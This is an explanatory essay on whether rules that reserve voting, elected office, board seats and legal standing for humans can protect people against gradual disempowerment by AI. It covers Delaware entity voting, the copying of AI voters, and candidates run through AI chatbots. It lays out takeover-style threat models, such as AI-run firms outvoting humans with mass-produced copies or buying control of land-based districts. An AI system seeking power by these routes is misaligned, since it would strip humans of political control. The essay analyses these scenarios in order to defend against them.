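# Human-only rules for voting, public office, company boards and legal standing as a protection against AI

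## Why reserve political and legal roles for humans?

As a rule, only humans may vote in national elections, sit in a parliament or judge a court case, and in some places only humans may sit on a company's board. Most of these rules are older than any AI system. They matter in a new way because AI can do a growing share of paid work and might in time run, or even own, much of the economy. If that happens, the positions that the law keeps for people (*reserved roles*) could leave humans with some power even if they control little of the wealth.

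Some scholars already rely on this idea. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. An obvious objection is that such companies would accumulate resources until AI controlled most of the economy and humans had little influence. In reply, they suggest taxes and redistribution, and argue that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Humans could use those powers to bar AI from critical sectors or to tie the size of an AI-run company to its record of trustworthiness. They give this reply only a few sentences, although much depends on it, because the plan gives AI wide economic powers on the expectation that humans will keep the political ones.

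### The legal terms

Lawyers call a human being a *natural person*. A company is a *juristic person*, a non-human entity with some legal rights and duties. A bakery company, for example, can own its ovens, sign a lease and be sued in its own name, even if every shareholder and employee has changed since it opened.

*Legal personhood* is the capacity to hold any rights or duties in law, and both natural and juristic persons have it. A day-old baby can inherit a house, but a dog cannot inherit anything, so an owner who wants to provide for a dog has to leave money with someone who will look after the animal. *Legal standing* is the narrower ability to bring a court case in one's own name. A tenant whose landlord wrongly keeps a deposit has standing to sue for it, but a neighbour who merely thinks the landlord behaved badly does not.

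An *eligibility rule* determines who may hold a role. For example, nobody under 35 may become president of the United States, however many votes they would get. Arbel and colleagues cite another such rule in Delaware's company statute, which requires directors to be natural persons. A company therefore cannot sit on another company's board, even if it owns every share.

Legal personhood does not qualify its holder for every role. A baby and an incorporated bakery are both legal persons, but neither can vote. In principle, an AI system could acquire the limited personhood that corporations have and still be barred from every role reserved for humans. A rule that only humans may be directors also applies whether or not a state has an exclusion law, which is a statute that denies AI systems personhood or particular roles.

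### Why humans may come to control less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling or scheming. On their account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The other reason, easy to overlook because no society has existed without it, is that these systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials to function, so whoever runs them has to keep those people alive, educated and more or less willing. AI that does the same work better and more cheaply removes that need. A government that lives off taxes on AI profits is then like an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because its revenue does not come from them. Losses of human influence in one area spread to others, since economic power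 brings political and cultural influence, which in turn protects economic power. The loss of control could be permanent, and could even lead to extinction if people can no longer command the resources they need to live. All of this could happen without anyone intending it, as firms, officials and consumers follow their local incentives.

Wages are the easiest part of the thesis to measure. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American GDP at around 60 percent for over a century. Recent official figures are lower. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports a share of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, down from 63.9 percent in early 2000. The index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series fell another 0.7 percent in the following quarter. It would be rash to blame AI, because that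 index implies that most of the decline since 2000 had happened by 2017, and Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, placed the record low before the AI boom began.

The case for a much larger fall rests on models of what comes next. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, supposes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, or "compute", and that the stock of compute grows without limit. In the simplest version of his model, total output is

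Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is all human skill converted into the compute needed to replicate it, and A is the output that one unit of compute yields. Labour's share of income is then H / (Q + H). Q keeps growing while H does not, so the share tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all the world's computers together manage about 10²¹, and that the total could one day reach 10⁵⁴. With eight billion people, human skill still dwarfs compute on these figures. At the far limit it would be roughly one part in 10²⁶.

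In Restrepo's model, workers earn the value of the compute they save, and total wages end up at least as high as before, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But their work no longer matters much to the economy. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped work today, but that nobody would miss them in the world he models. Workers lose this importance even though no AI in the model breaks a law or disobeys an instruction.

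Humans' wage share can fall without a fall in their *resource share*, the fraction of all wealth, computing power and productive capacity that they control. Most income in Restrepo's model goes to the owners of compute, who could all be human. Whether people could keep that ownership is disputed. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares them to the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system but became a minor force within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence. Much of the new wealth from factories and railways went to newcomers, and investors cannot buy shares in advance in every firm that will later be founded. Managers also know far more about a business than its shareholders do, and that gap would widen if the managers were AI systems that worked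 faster than any human overseer.

In Millidge's calculation, existing owners capture 99 percent of the value in each round of growth, and AI agents with their own money capture the other 1 percent. If the whole stock of capital turns over each round, the owners' share after *n* rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below half at round 69. Millidge thinks the real capture rate is probably under 50 percent, and at 50 percent the owners' share falls below 1 percent in seven rounds. The calculation assumes that no wealth flows back from the AI agents. A tax on AI-held wealth could halt the decline, but humans would need political power to levy it, which Millidge expects them to keep longer than economic power.

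The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* differs in forecasting that AI would entrench incumbents. But it raises a similar worry about everyone else, that a society has less reason to care about its people once machines replace their labour.

### Copying a rival's strategy

People who can no longer compete as workers might still get what they want. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but its aim comes from the parents' care for their children. AI could likewise do all the work while humans decide what it is for, if people own AI systems that reliably do what their owners want. How those people would fare against AI systems with goals of their own is a further question.

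Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) offers a fairly hopeful answer. Suppose humans control 99 percent of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from theirs, controls 1 percent. Suppose also that the humans split into 99 groups with 1 percent each, and every group uses its own AI systems to copy whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence over the long-run future. If the unaligned AI builds a profitable company, each group does too, and the profits go into the group's bank account. Since all hundred players have equal resources and equally good strategies, by symmetry each should expect a hundredth of the eventual influence. Together, the humans should expect 99 percent, the same as their initial share of resources. Christiano credits the symmetry argument to Jessica Taylor.

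The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of *flexible influence*. Flexible influence is power, such as money, that its holder can use for almost any goal and can decide how to use later. Christiano thinks the assumption is strictly false but close enough to the truth to reason from, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not learn how to build AI that does what they want, in which case only the unaligned AI could use the strategy "build a very smart AI". Another is that humans may spend less of what they have on future influence. If the AI spends everything and humans spend a tenth, an AI that would otherwise have 1 percent of the influence could end up with about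 10 percent.

Even where it works, the strategy-stealing argument only preserves the shares of resources that the players start with. If humans hold 1 percent of resources, they can expect about 1 percent of the influence. They may get less, because, as Christiano notes, a majority can copy a minority's strategies but not the other way round, and a majority can also stop a minority from acting. So if humans' share of resources shrinks, they will need some influence that does not depend on resources.

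Christiano raises a difficulty for his own assumption by imagining a parliament with obscure rules, where certain manoeuvres favour one set of values. Supporters of other values have no equivalent manoeuvre, even if they are as rich and clever as the people they want to imitate. Christiano is not discussing roles reserved for humans, but they fit the description well. If only humans may vote, for example, an AI-run company cannot vote even if it has a trillion dollars.

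Political and legal power comes with a role. A voter cannot lawfully sell a vote, save it for a later election, or invest it to gain more votes. A judge can decide only the cases before the court, and only until retirement. These restrictions make such power a poor tool for general ambitions, but they also make it hard to compete away, because it cannot be accumulated the way money can. The protection depends on the existing rules staying in place. In his own example, Christiano suggests that strategy-stealing might still be possible if groups keep the option of setting up a different parliament, with rules that favour nobody in particular.

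### The protective argument

The case for human-only rules as a protection against AI comes down to four premises, which need to hold for each role separately:

1. The eligibility rule keeps non-humans out of the role.
2. The rule survives challenges in court and attempts at repeal.
3. The role controls things that matter.
4. The humans who hold the role use it for humans at large.

If no rule reserves a political or legal role for humans, or the rule has a gap, an AI system or a company it runs can lawfully take that role. Humans would then have to compete with AI for it, and they may lose because they have fewer resources.

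A human-only rule stops protecting people if a court strikes it down or a legislature repeals it. The delay might still be worth having if people use the time to build something more durable. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, but think they may be important steps towards more durable solutions.

Humans could also keep these roles but lose real authority over outcomes, leaving them with only formal authority, the legal right to decide. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the law already is. How bad this would be depends on whether it is reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if every realistic means of restoring it is gone. By that test, an office without real authority could still have some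 value if its holders could use it to take back control.

The last premise fails if people in a powerful office use it for themselves or for whoever pays them. Humans then still hold power, but most humans get nothing from it. The premise could also fail without corruption. Christiano worries that people may be easier to persuade of some values than of others, which would give an advantage to anyone whose values are easier to promote. Others might sincerely side with AI. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that a peaceful loss of human control need not be bad, on the view that AI agents deserve the future as much as human children do. A voter who agreed might support giving AIs the vote on principle.

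At least two of the argument's premises are probably not independent, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Giving each premise an 80 percent chance and multiplying would put the whole argument at about 41 percent, but only if the premises were independent. When a role controls very little, few people have reason to challenge the rule that reserves it for humans, so the rule may last for decades. If the role decides what AI-run companies may do, those companies and their owners have good reason to sue, lobby for repeal or look for a way round the rule. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, for limits on AI in general, the incentive to circumvent a limit grows with the value it sacrifices.

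## Who may vote, and the problem of voters that can be copied

Only humans vote for national parliaments and presidents, but some places let companies and other legal entities vote below the national level. Companies and associations choose some members of Hong Kong's legislature, businesses vote in the City of London, and in a few Delaware towns a hotel or a family trust can help elect the council. Nobody designed these rules with AI in mind, but they show what can happen when an owner can create a new voter by filing paperwork.

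### Express words and assumptions

Few electoral laws contain the word "human". The US Constitution protects the voting rights of citizens aged 18 or over, and it grants citizenship to persons "born or naturalized in the United States", which excludes companies. In Britain, a 1983 Act gives the parliamentary vote to a registered "person" of voting age who is a British, Irish or qualifying Commonwealth citizen. British statutes ordinarily use "person" to cover companies too, so the age and nationality conditions are what exclude them. The drafters could assume that any voter with an age and a nationality would be human.

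A Delaware case weakens that assumption. The state's constitution gives the vote in statewide general elections to "every citizen" who meets age and residence conditions. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, relied on this clause when it sued a town that lets companies vote. The judge, Karsnitz (2026), wrote in *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island* that the clause does not cover town elections, and that even if it did, the word "citizen" would not necessarily exclude companies and trusts. The second point was an aside, and the ACLU had not argued it, but it shows that a court may decline to read "human" into a law that leaves the word out. In almost all of Delaware, town charters determine who may vote in town elections, so whether non-humans may vote depends on how each charter is worded.

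The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act Proposing An Amendment To Article V Of The Delaware Constitution* (2026), or House Bill 430, would make the rule explicit for every election in the state: "Only natural persons may vote". A second sentence would bar treating "corporations and other artificial entities" as natural persons for this purpose. The bill does not mention AI, but the two sentences together would make it very hard to argue that an AI system may vote.

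### Delaware's voting companies

In the 1960s, Newark, Delaware, gave property-owning companies a vote, but only in referendums on borrowing. According to the Associated Press' *Newark Could Consider Law Barring Some from Voting Twice* (2018), the aim was to give out-of-town owners a say in elections that involved tax increases. Few people noticed the rule until June 2018, when the city asked voters to approve $27.6 million of debt.

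Shannon (2019) explains in *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter* that each company had one vote, cast by a human representative, however many properties it owned. But developers often set up a separate limited liability company (LLC) for each project so that none is liable for another's debts, and the same person could vote on behalf of all of them. One development firm's lawyer voted 31 times, and others voted ten, nine and eight times. Homeowners could also gain a second vote by transferring their house to a new LLC, as *Only person with 'heartbeat,' not companies, should vote in Newark elections* (2019) points out.

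The lawyer's 31 ballots did not change the outcome. They were about 1.4 percent of the total, and even the closest of the four questions passed by 769 votes (City of Newark, 2018). The council still voted unanimously to end the practice, and the state legislature agreed. *House Bill 109* (Delaware General Assembly, 2019) removed companies from the city's borrowing referendums and limited people who were both residents and owners to one vote.

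In 2023, Seaford tried to move the other way with a charter change that would have given one vote to each property-owning company, partnership or trust, cast by an authorised Delaware resident. The drafters had learned from Newark. According to the Associated Press' *Delaware House approves bill allowing business entities to vote*, each entity would have had to name all its *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own it, and officials would have checked those names against the voter rolls to catch related companies. The state House rejected the bill on a Thursday and passed it 35–6 the next day, after a deal that also allowed a vote on a $1.4 billion capital budget. The Senate never took it up. The deal is more worrying for supporters of human-only voting than the bill itself, because it suggests that legislators may trade the principle for something they want more.

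The longest dispute concerns Fenwick Island, a beach town with about 400 full-time residents. Since 2008, its charter has given a vote to every Delaware company, partnership or trust that owns property there, under the principle of "one person/entity, one vote". *In Delaware, corporations can vote in local elections* (Nissenbaum, 2026) describes a 65-room hotel that has a vote. An adult human US citizen with a notarised power of attorney from the entity must cast its ballot. WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’* reports that 214 such entities were on the roll in October 2025, or 12 percent of registered voters. In the 2024 election, 109 entities voted, casting about 23 percent of the ballots. Entities therefore appear to turn out at a much higher rate than other voters, although the roll dates from more than a year after the election.

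It is less clear how many votes one owner can control in Fenwick. Spotlight Delaware (2025) reports that a person may vote only once, whether as a resident or for a company, which would rule out a repeat of Newark's 31 ballots. But the ACLU's lawyers point out in *Appellant's Opening Brief* (Bernstein, Beehler and Silberglied, 2026) that the charter sets no limit on the number of entities that can vote through one property, and no minimum share that each must own. An owner could apparently form ten LLCs, give each a tenth of the same house, and find ten friends to cast the votes. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. Most of the town's voting entities are trusts, which the mayor describes as mainly family arrangements for passing on homes.

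The ACLU sued in December 2025, arguing that votes by artificial entities dilute human votes and so breach the state constitution's requirement that elections be "free and equal". It noted that the candidate who took the last seat in 2024 won by only 55 votes, about half the number of entity ballots. If each entity backed either the winner or the runner-up, around three-quarters would have had to choose the winner for their ballots to have decided the seat. Karsnitz called the claim speculative and dismissed the case in May 2026. Under his test, an election is equal if each ballot has the same effect as every other, and an entity's ballot counts once, like a human's. This test would do little to stop mass-produced voters, since a thousand ballots from a thousand shell companies would all count equally. Karsnitz mentioned HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, controlling a small town,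 but called the idea "the stuff of science fiction" and left the policy to legislators.

House Bill 430, a proposed amendment to Delaware's constitution, passed both chambers in June 2026. It received exactly the 28 votes it needed in the House, according to Delaware House Republicans' *Eight Proposed Constitutional Amendments Await the Next General Assembly* (2026). The next General Assembly must pass it again by two-thirds in each chamber, and no referendum follows. The ACLU appealed, and the state Supreme Court heard argument in September. The ACLU of Delaware records that the court paused the case in November to give the legislature time to consider the bill. The Town of Fenwick Island argues in its *Fenwick Supreme Court Answering Brief* (2026) that the move to amend the constitution confirms that the charter is lawful now. Fenwick cancelled its 2026 election for lack of candidates,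 so its next election is due in August 2027.

The bill's opponents argue that companies and trusts pay local taxes and should not face taxation without representation. For those who accept this argument, it would become stronger as humans' share of resources fell, for example if AI-run companies owned most of a town's property and paid most of its taxes. The bill's sponsor, Kerri Evelyn Harris, rejects the link between taxes and votes, arguing in Delaware House Democrats' *House Passes Legislation to Strengthen the Democratic Process in the First State* (2026) that governments get their legitimacy from the consent of human beings, so only humans should vote.

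For now, an AI-run company could in principle buy a house in Fenwick and register to vote, if company law allowed such companies. A human acting as the company's agent would have to cast the ballot and would have the formal authority to do so, but the AI might actually decide the vote.

### Votes by wealth and by workforce

Delaware's towns give each entity one vote, but the United States Supreme Court has approved a system that gives more votes to owners of more valuable land. The district in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973) managed water for about 193,000 acres of farmland in California. Only landowners could elect its board, which excluded any of the district's 77 residents who owned no land. Each landowner had one vote for every $100 of assessed land value, and companies voted through human representatives. Four companies farmed about 85 percent of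 the land, and the largest, J. G. Boswell, had 37,825 votes, enough to choose a majority of the board.

Some smaller landowners and a resident sued, and lost by six votes to three. The majority held that the usual rule of one person, one vote did not apply, because the district had a narrow purpose and its costs fell on landowners in proportion to the value of their land. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, called the result a "corporate political kingdom". He described how the board set aside a proposal during floods in 1969 to store water on a lake bed where Boswell had a farming lease. The house of the resident who sued was about 15 feet below the flood's crest.

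*Salyer* allows votes by wealth in bodies that courts class as limited, though it does not let companies vote for a governor or a city council. A limited body can still control something that people cannot do without. In *Ball v. James* (1981), the Court applied the same reasoning to an Arizona district that sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people and gave landowners votes by acreage. If AI-owned companies bought enough land in a district like Tulare Lake, they could lawfully gain control of its water without any change in the law on who may vote for the legislature.

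The City of London, London's historic financial district, ties business votes to people instead. Parliament abolished business voting in the rest of Britain in 1969 but kept it in the City, which has fewer than 10,000 residents and several hundred thousand workers. Under a 2002 Act, a company with up to nine workers there appoints one voter. Larger companies appoint one voter for every five workers up to 50, and one for every 50 workers after that, so a company with 1,000 workers appoints 29. The company chooses the voters, but they are human and vote by secret ballot, which makes it hard for an employer to enforce its wishes. Critics fought the bill for about four years, arguing that it strengthened business at the expense of residents, but it passed and the system is still in place.

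AI would affect these two systems in opposite ways. A firm in Tulare Lake that replaced all its workers with machines would keep all its votes and could use the savings to buy more land. A firm in the City that cut its staff from 1,000 people to nine would go from 29 voters to one, however rich it became.

### How copying breaks one person, one vote

Suppose a country gave AI systems the vote directly. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), point out that digital minds could reproduce far faster than humans. Raising a human voter takes nearly two decades, while a program can be copied as fast as its owner can supply hardware. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, add that advanced AI systems would take vastly more computing power to develop than to run, so a developer could profit from running very many copies of a system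 once it had made one.

Take a city with 100,000 human voters, and a firm that runs 150,000 copies of an AI system there. If each copy has one vote, the firm's systems have

150,000 / (100,000 + 150,000) = 60 percent

of the total. No human has lost the right to vote, and every ballot counts equally, but the humans can no longer win an election against the copies even if they all agree. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes the same danger, that a single company could create very large numbers of digital voters and concentrate political power in itself or in a "hive mind" of AI systems.

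A firm would rarely need its copies to be a majority of voters. If the 100,000 humans split 52 to 48 percent, the losing side trails by 4,000 votes, and the firm could reverse the result with 4,001 copies that all vote for that side. Those copies would be less than 4 percent of the enlarged electorate. Identical copies with identical instructions might all vote the same way, which human groups of that size seldom do.

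WHYY reports that Delaware has 2.1 million registered corporations, more than twice its human population. If each had a vote in state elections, corporations would make up about two-thirds of the electorate. Fenwick avoids this only because entities that vote there must own property in the town, which has about 800 properties. There would be no comparable limit on the number of programs that could vote if each needed only a server.

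### Attempts to make AI votes copy-proof

Allowing one vote per model would make 150,000 copies of the same system share a single vote, but a firm could get around this rule by making its copies slightly different. Developers routinely retrain an existing model on a little extra data to give it new skills or a new manner. A firm could do this 150,000 times and claim 150,000 models. Officials would then have to decide how different two systems must be to count as two voters. A strict standard could be unfair to copies that had spent years in different jobs and had separate memories and aims, since they might have as much claim to separate votes as human twins do.

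One vote per owner avoids the question of what a model is. But a human owner already has a vote, so the AI's vote either adds nothing or gives the owner a second one. If companies count as owners, the Newark problem returns, because a firm can divide its systems among as many companies as it likes. Seaford's remedy of tracing each company to its beneficial owners would catch many of these schemes, but it would fail for an AI system with no owner or a chain of companies that ends with another AI system instead of a person. A vote that belongs to the owner also does not represent the AI, which defeats the purpose if AI was given the vote because it has interests of its own.

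A cleverer rule would split an original's vote between it and its copies. If an AI system with one vote made 99 copies of itself, each of the hundred would have a hundredth of a vote, so copying would not gain it any votes. But someone would still have to decide which newly trained systems start with a whole vote, and a developer could try to get more votes by training many small systems from scratch instead of copying a large one. The rule would also leave later copies with almost no political voice, however long they lived as separate beings.

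Capping the total AI share of the vote limits the damage without removing it. Suppose all AI voters together had 10 percent of the vote, whatever their number. If humans split 52 to 48, they would contribute 46.8 and 43.2 points to the two sides, and a united AI bloc could lift the smaller side to 53.2. The bloc would decide every reasonably close election. People would still have a reason to make copies, since whoever ran most of them would control most of the 10 percent.

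A waiting period, such as 18 years of continuous operation, would make it slower and more expensive to mass-produce voters. But a firm with enough money could still start running a million copies at once and wait for them to qualify. Officials would also have to decide whether a copy made yesterday, with 18 years of its original's memories, counted as 18 years old or one day old.

If votes are weighted by resources, as in Tulare Lake, an AI system gains little by copying itself. Two copies would share the land or money that one held before, and so would have about the same number of votes in total. But political power would then follow wealth, and humans would lose the influence that the protective argument is meant to preserve.

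Counting voters gives an advantage to whoever can create them most easily, while allocating votes by resources favors whoever has the most. A human-only rule also counts voters, but nobody can mass-produce adult humans, and parents cannot dictate how their grown children vote. This is a reason to reserve the vote for humans whether or not AI systems are conscious or deserve rights. It also fits the narrower policy that AI Frontiers prefers. AI Frontiers considers it too early for broad laws against AI personhood, but suggests that a ban on AI voting alone would deal better with the copying problem.

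### Would excluding AI be unjust?

A human-only rule could still be unjust if some AI systems had lives and interests like ours. Bradley and Saad list wrongful disenfranchisement among ten ways people could mistreat AI systems while trying to make them safe. Their main example is Emma, an imagined computer emulation of a human brain, built from scans of thousands of volunteers. In the story, scientists have good evidence that a perfect emulation would be conscious, and Emma comes to think coherently and does better than expected on intelligence tests.

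Suppose that Emma must obey the law but has no say in making it. If a government treated a human adult that way because of what their body was made of, most people would call it a grave injustice. The objection is that treating Emma this way would be just as wrong, since a government can advance or damage Emma's interests as easily as anyone else's. The argument does not require proof that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests in its own right.

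Harris's appeal to human consent does not answer this. Harris explains why a government needs the consent of humans but assumes that it needs nobody else's. Past electorates could have used the same argument to limit the vote to men or property owners.

Another reply is that no present system is like Emma. An AI Frontiers article says that today's language models probably do not warrant legal personhood, let alone political rights. That may be a good reason to exclude them now, but it weakens as evidence that AIs have interests grows, and a constitutional rule written today would also cover later systems.

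The copying problem is a better reply because it does not deny that Emma matters. If Emma could vote and her developer could make 150,000 more Emmas, giving each copy an equal vote would mean that no human's vote in the city could ever change a result. A government may refuse that outcome without thinking less of Emma than of a human. But this is a reason to control copying, and only a weak reason to exclude a single Emma whom nobody may copy. To exclude her too, a defender of the human-only rule has to argue that the exception would be too hard to police. That is plausible, given how each of the fixes fails, but Emma would then be denied a vote because of what others might do with copies of her.

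An AI's vote might also express its developer's opinion rather than its own. Karsnitz, summarising earlier Delaware cases, describes a free election as one in which voters follow their own consciences, without intimidation or improper influence. Developers can adjust an AI system's goals, which is a far more direct influence than a campaign advertisement or a strict upbringing. If a firm trained its systems to favour low corporate taxes, their votes would in effect be the firm's. AI Frontiers suggests that taking part in elections might teach AI agents civic norms, but that would be of little use if the firm could train those norms away. Bradley and Saad have an answer to this worry, since they count modifying Emma's goals among the things that may wrong her. It would be strange if a developer could justify denying Emma the vote by pointing out that it had also wronged her by changing her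 goals.

Perhaps AI systems could have protection without votes. Children and foreign residents usually cannot vote in national elections, but the law still forbids anyone to assault or enslave them. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources: digital minds get everything, humans get everything, or digital minds get 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. If AI makes the world rich enough, the third would be almost as good as the first for digital minds and nearly as good as the second for humans. This reasoning does not apply to votes, because humans could live very well on 0.01 percent of a vast fortune, but with 0.01 percent of the votes they would lose every contested election and depend on the majority to leave their share alone. If only humans could vote, Emma would depend on them in the same way, and excluded groups have often fared badly under electorates that promised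 to look after them. Emma's exclusion would also be permanent under such a rule, whereas children grow up and foreign residents can often become citizens.

The strongest reason to exclude AI for now is that a human electorate that came to see the rule as unjust could admit AI voters later. If it admitted them first and copies became the majority, humans could lawfully take back control only if enough of the copies agreed. Bradley and Saad would rather avoid the choice by delaying the creation of beings like Emma until people know how to treat them ethically, though they doubt that this option will last. If such beings arrive anyway, a constitutional rule will be harder to revise than an ordinary law. If House Bill 430 became part of Delaware's constitution, repealing it would take two-thirds of both chambers in two successive legislatures, and the AI systems it excluded would have no vote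 in electing either legislature.

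## Elected office and government ministers

The rules on who may hold elected office rarely require explicitly that the person be human. Most set a minimum age and require citizenship. Many also require residence, and some let only registered voters stand. An AI system does not meet these conditions as officials now apply them.

### Conditions written for people

Under the US Constitution, "No Person shall be a Representative" unless they are at least 25, have been a citizen for seven years and live in the state they represent. Senators must be at least 30 and have been citizens for nine years. The president must be a "natural born Citizen", at least 35 years old, who has lived in the country for 14 years. As in Britain's voting law, most of the exclusion comes from these conditions rather than from the word "Person".

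Of the US Constitution's age, residence and citizenship requirements for federal office, citizenship is the hardest for an AI system to meet. Age normally runs from birth, but a lawyer could argue that an AI system's age should run from the day it first worked. On that reading, ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, already meets the minimum age for president. Residence is no great obstacle, since the law already gives companies a home state and could do the same for a program. But people acquire citizenship by birth, through their parents or by naturalisation, and Congress wrote the naturalisation rules for human immigrants. If Congress changed those rules, and the courts accepted that a program could be a "Person", an AI system might qualify for the House after seven years as a citizen. It still could not become president, because the Constitution requires a natural-born citizen.

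Britain has fewer requirements for candidates than the United States. Candidates for Parliament must be at least 18 and British or Irish citizens, according to Euronews' *Meet AI Steve, the UK’s avatar election candidate* (2024), though some Commonwealth citizens also qualify. Candidates need not live in the constituency or be on the electoral register. The citizenship requirement therefore matters even more in Britain than in the United States, and Parliament can change it with an ordinary Act.

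Wyoming requires candidates for office to be "qualified electors", meaning people entitled to vote. When a radio host asked the secretary of state, Chuck Gray, whether any law specifically barred AI candidates, he cited this rule. KGAB's *Secretary Of State Says AI Candidate Can’t Run Under Wyoming Law* quotes his reasoning: "A qualified elector is a person." Where such a rule applies, a law that reserves the vote for natural persons, like the amendment proposed in Delaware, also keeps AI systems out of offices that only voters may hold. But a state that gave AI systems the vote might also open those offices to them, perhaps without anyone debating that change.

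### VIC in Wyoming

In 2024, Victor Miller applied to run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, under the name VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen. VIC was a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Miller promised that VIC would make the decisions if he won. He would be its "meat avatar", the human who would sign the paperwork and meet the public.

Gray objected in a letter to the city clerk. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Chuck Gray Wants To Shut Down Wyoming’s First AI Candidate* (2024), he accepted that Miller was a qualified elector but said that VIC was not. The decision belonged to the county clerk, Debra Lee, who announced in July that Miller was the only candidate. Laramie County's official statement, *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024), says that VIC cannot run because it is not a registered voter.

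Lee also refused to print "VIC" on the ballot as Miller's own name. Wyoming lets candidates use the name by which people generally know them, but Miller had by then spoken to 40 or 50 news outlets and had repeatedly told reporters that he and VIC were separate.

The county required only that the name on the ballot belong to a human who met the conditions, and it did not object to Miller's promise to follow a chatbot's instructions in office. Wolfson (2024), in *AI Candidate Can Run For Cheyenne Mayor, But Won't Be On Ballot*, quotes Brad Lund, a lawyer for the county: "Our only major concern was that the government is run by human beings." Lund said the county never considered throwing out the campaign as a whole.

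During the campaign, OpenAI shut VIC down for breaking the company's ban on election campaigning, and Miller rebuilt it on what he called a "burner account". To Lund, this showed a wider problem, that a government run by AI could stop working whenever the company behind the AI chose to switch it off. That is a good reason to want a human in office even if one thinks the AI would govern better. Cheyenne's voters can remove a mayor at the next election, but they have no say over who runs OpenAI. Miller responded by starting work on an open-source bot that no company could delete, though this would not settle who controls the bot's goals.

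In the August primary Miller won 327 of 11,036 votes, or 3 percent, and came fourth of six. The incumbent won 6,286.

Miller tried again in May 2026, seeking the Republican nomination for the US Senate under the single name "Victor". Gray's office rejected the application and asked him to resubmit it and make clear that he was a qualified elector "rather than an AI bot", according to a press release from the Wyoming Secretary of State (2026). Miller went to federal court instead. KOWB's *Artificial Intelligence Run For Wyoming U.S. Senate Seat Rejected* reports that Judge Alan B. Johnson denied his request for an emergency order on 29 May, finding that Miller was unlikely to win the case and had not suffered irreparable harm.

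Miller then amended his complaint. Its 11 claims include compelled speech, unequal treatment and overreach by Gray's office (McFarland, *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot*, 2026). The amended case was still pending in June, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026), and the Republican primary it concerned took place in August.

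Miller's legal case depends on his being human, so even a complete victory would not have established that an AI system can be a senator. His complaint says that he meets every qualification himself, that people know him as Victor, and that no other candidate had to confirm in writing that they were a person.

Gray replied that state and federal law both require a human candidate. For the Senate, only federal law can impose that requirement, because the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995) that states cannot add to the Constitution's qualifications for Congress. Wyoming's "qualified elector" rule therefore could not keep out anyone who met the Constitution's conditions on age, citizenship and residence. An AI system is ineligible because it is not a citizen.

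Miller's nephew Landon made the same pledge to VIC and filed for a seat on Cheyenne's city council. The city clerk listed him under his full name as one of nine candidates. Miller calls the avatar method "bulletproof", and he is probably right about eligibility. The eligibility rules cover who holds an office, not how that person makes decisions, so a human who merely follows an AI's advice meets them.

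### AI Steve and Gaitana

Steve Endacott, a British businessman, stood as an independent in Brighton Pavilion in the July 2024 general election. He chaired Neural Voice, an AI company, and campaigned through its avatar, AI Steve. The avatar could hold up to 10,000 conversations at once, according to NDTV's *AI candidate makes UK poll debut, gets 179 votes, finishes last*. It was to talk to voters around the clock and draft policies for 500 human "validators" to vet. If elected, Endacott would attend Parliament in person and vote according to the feedback the platform had collected.

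The Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, saw no legal difficulty. It said the elected candidate would be the member of Parliament, not "any AI generated application they choose to use", as Fox News' *UK parliamentary candidate runs as 'first AI lawmaker' with interactive AI avatar* reports. A British MP is legally free to vote as they like, so only his own promise would have bound Endacott to the platform's answers.

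Britain was more permissive than Wyoming about the name, and no court had to decide what AI Steve was. Rappler reported before the vote that ballot papers would carry the name "AI Steve", while the results site Beyond the Vote lists him as "Steve AI". He finished last of eight candidates, with 179 of 52,363 votes (0.3 percent). The Green candidate, Siân Berry, won the seat.

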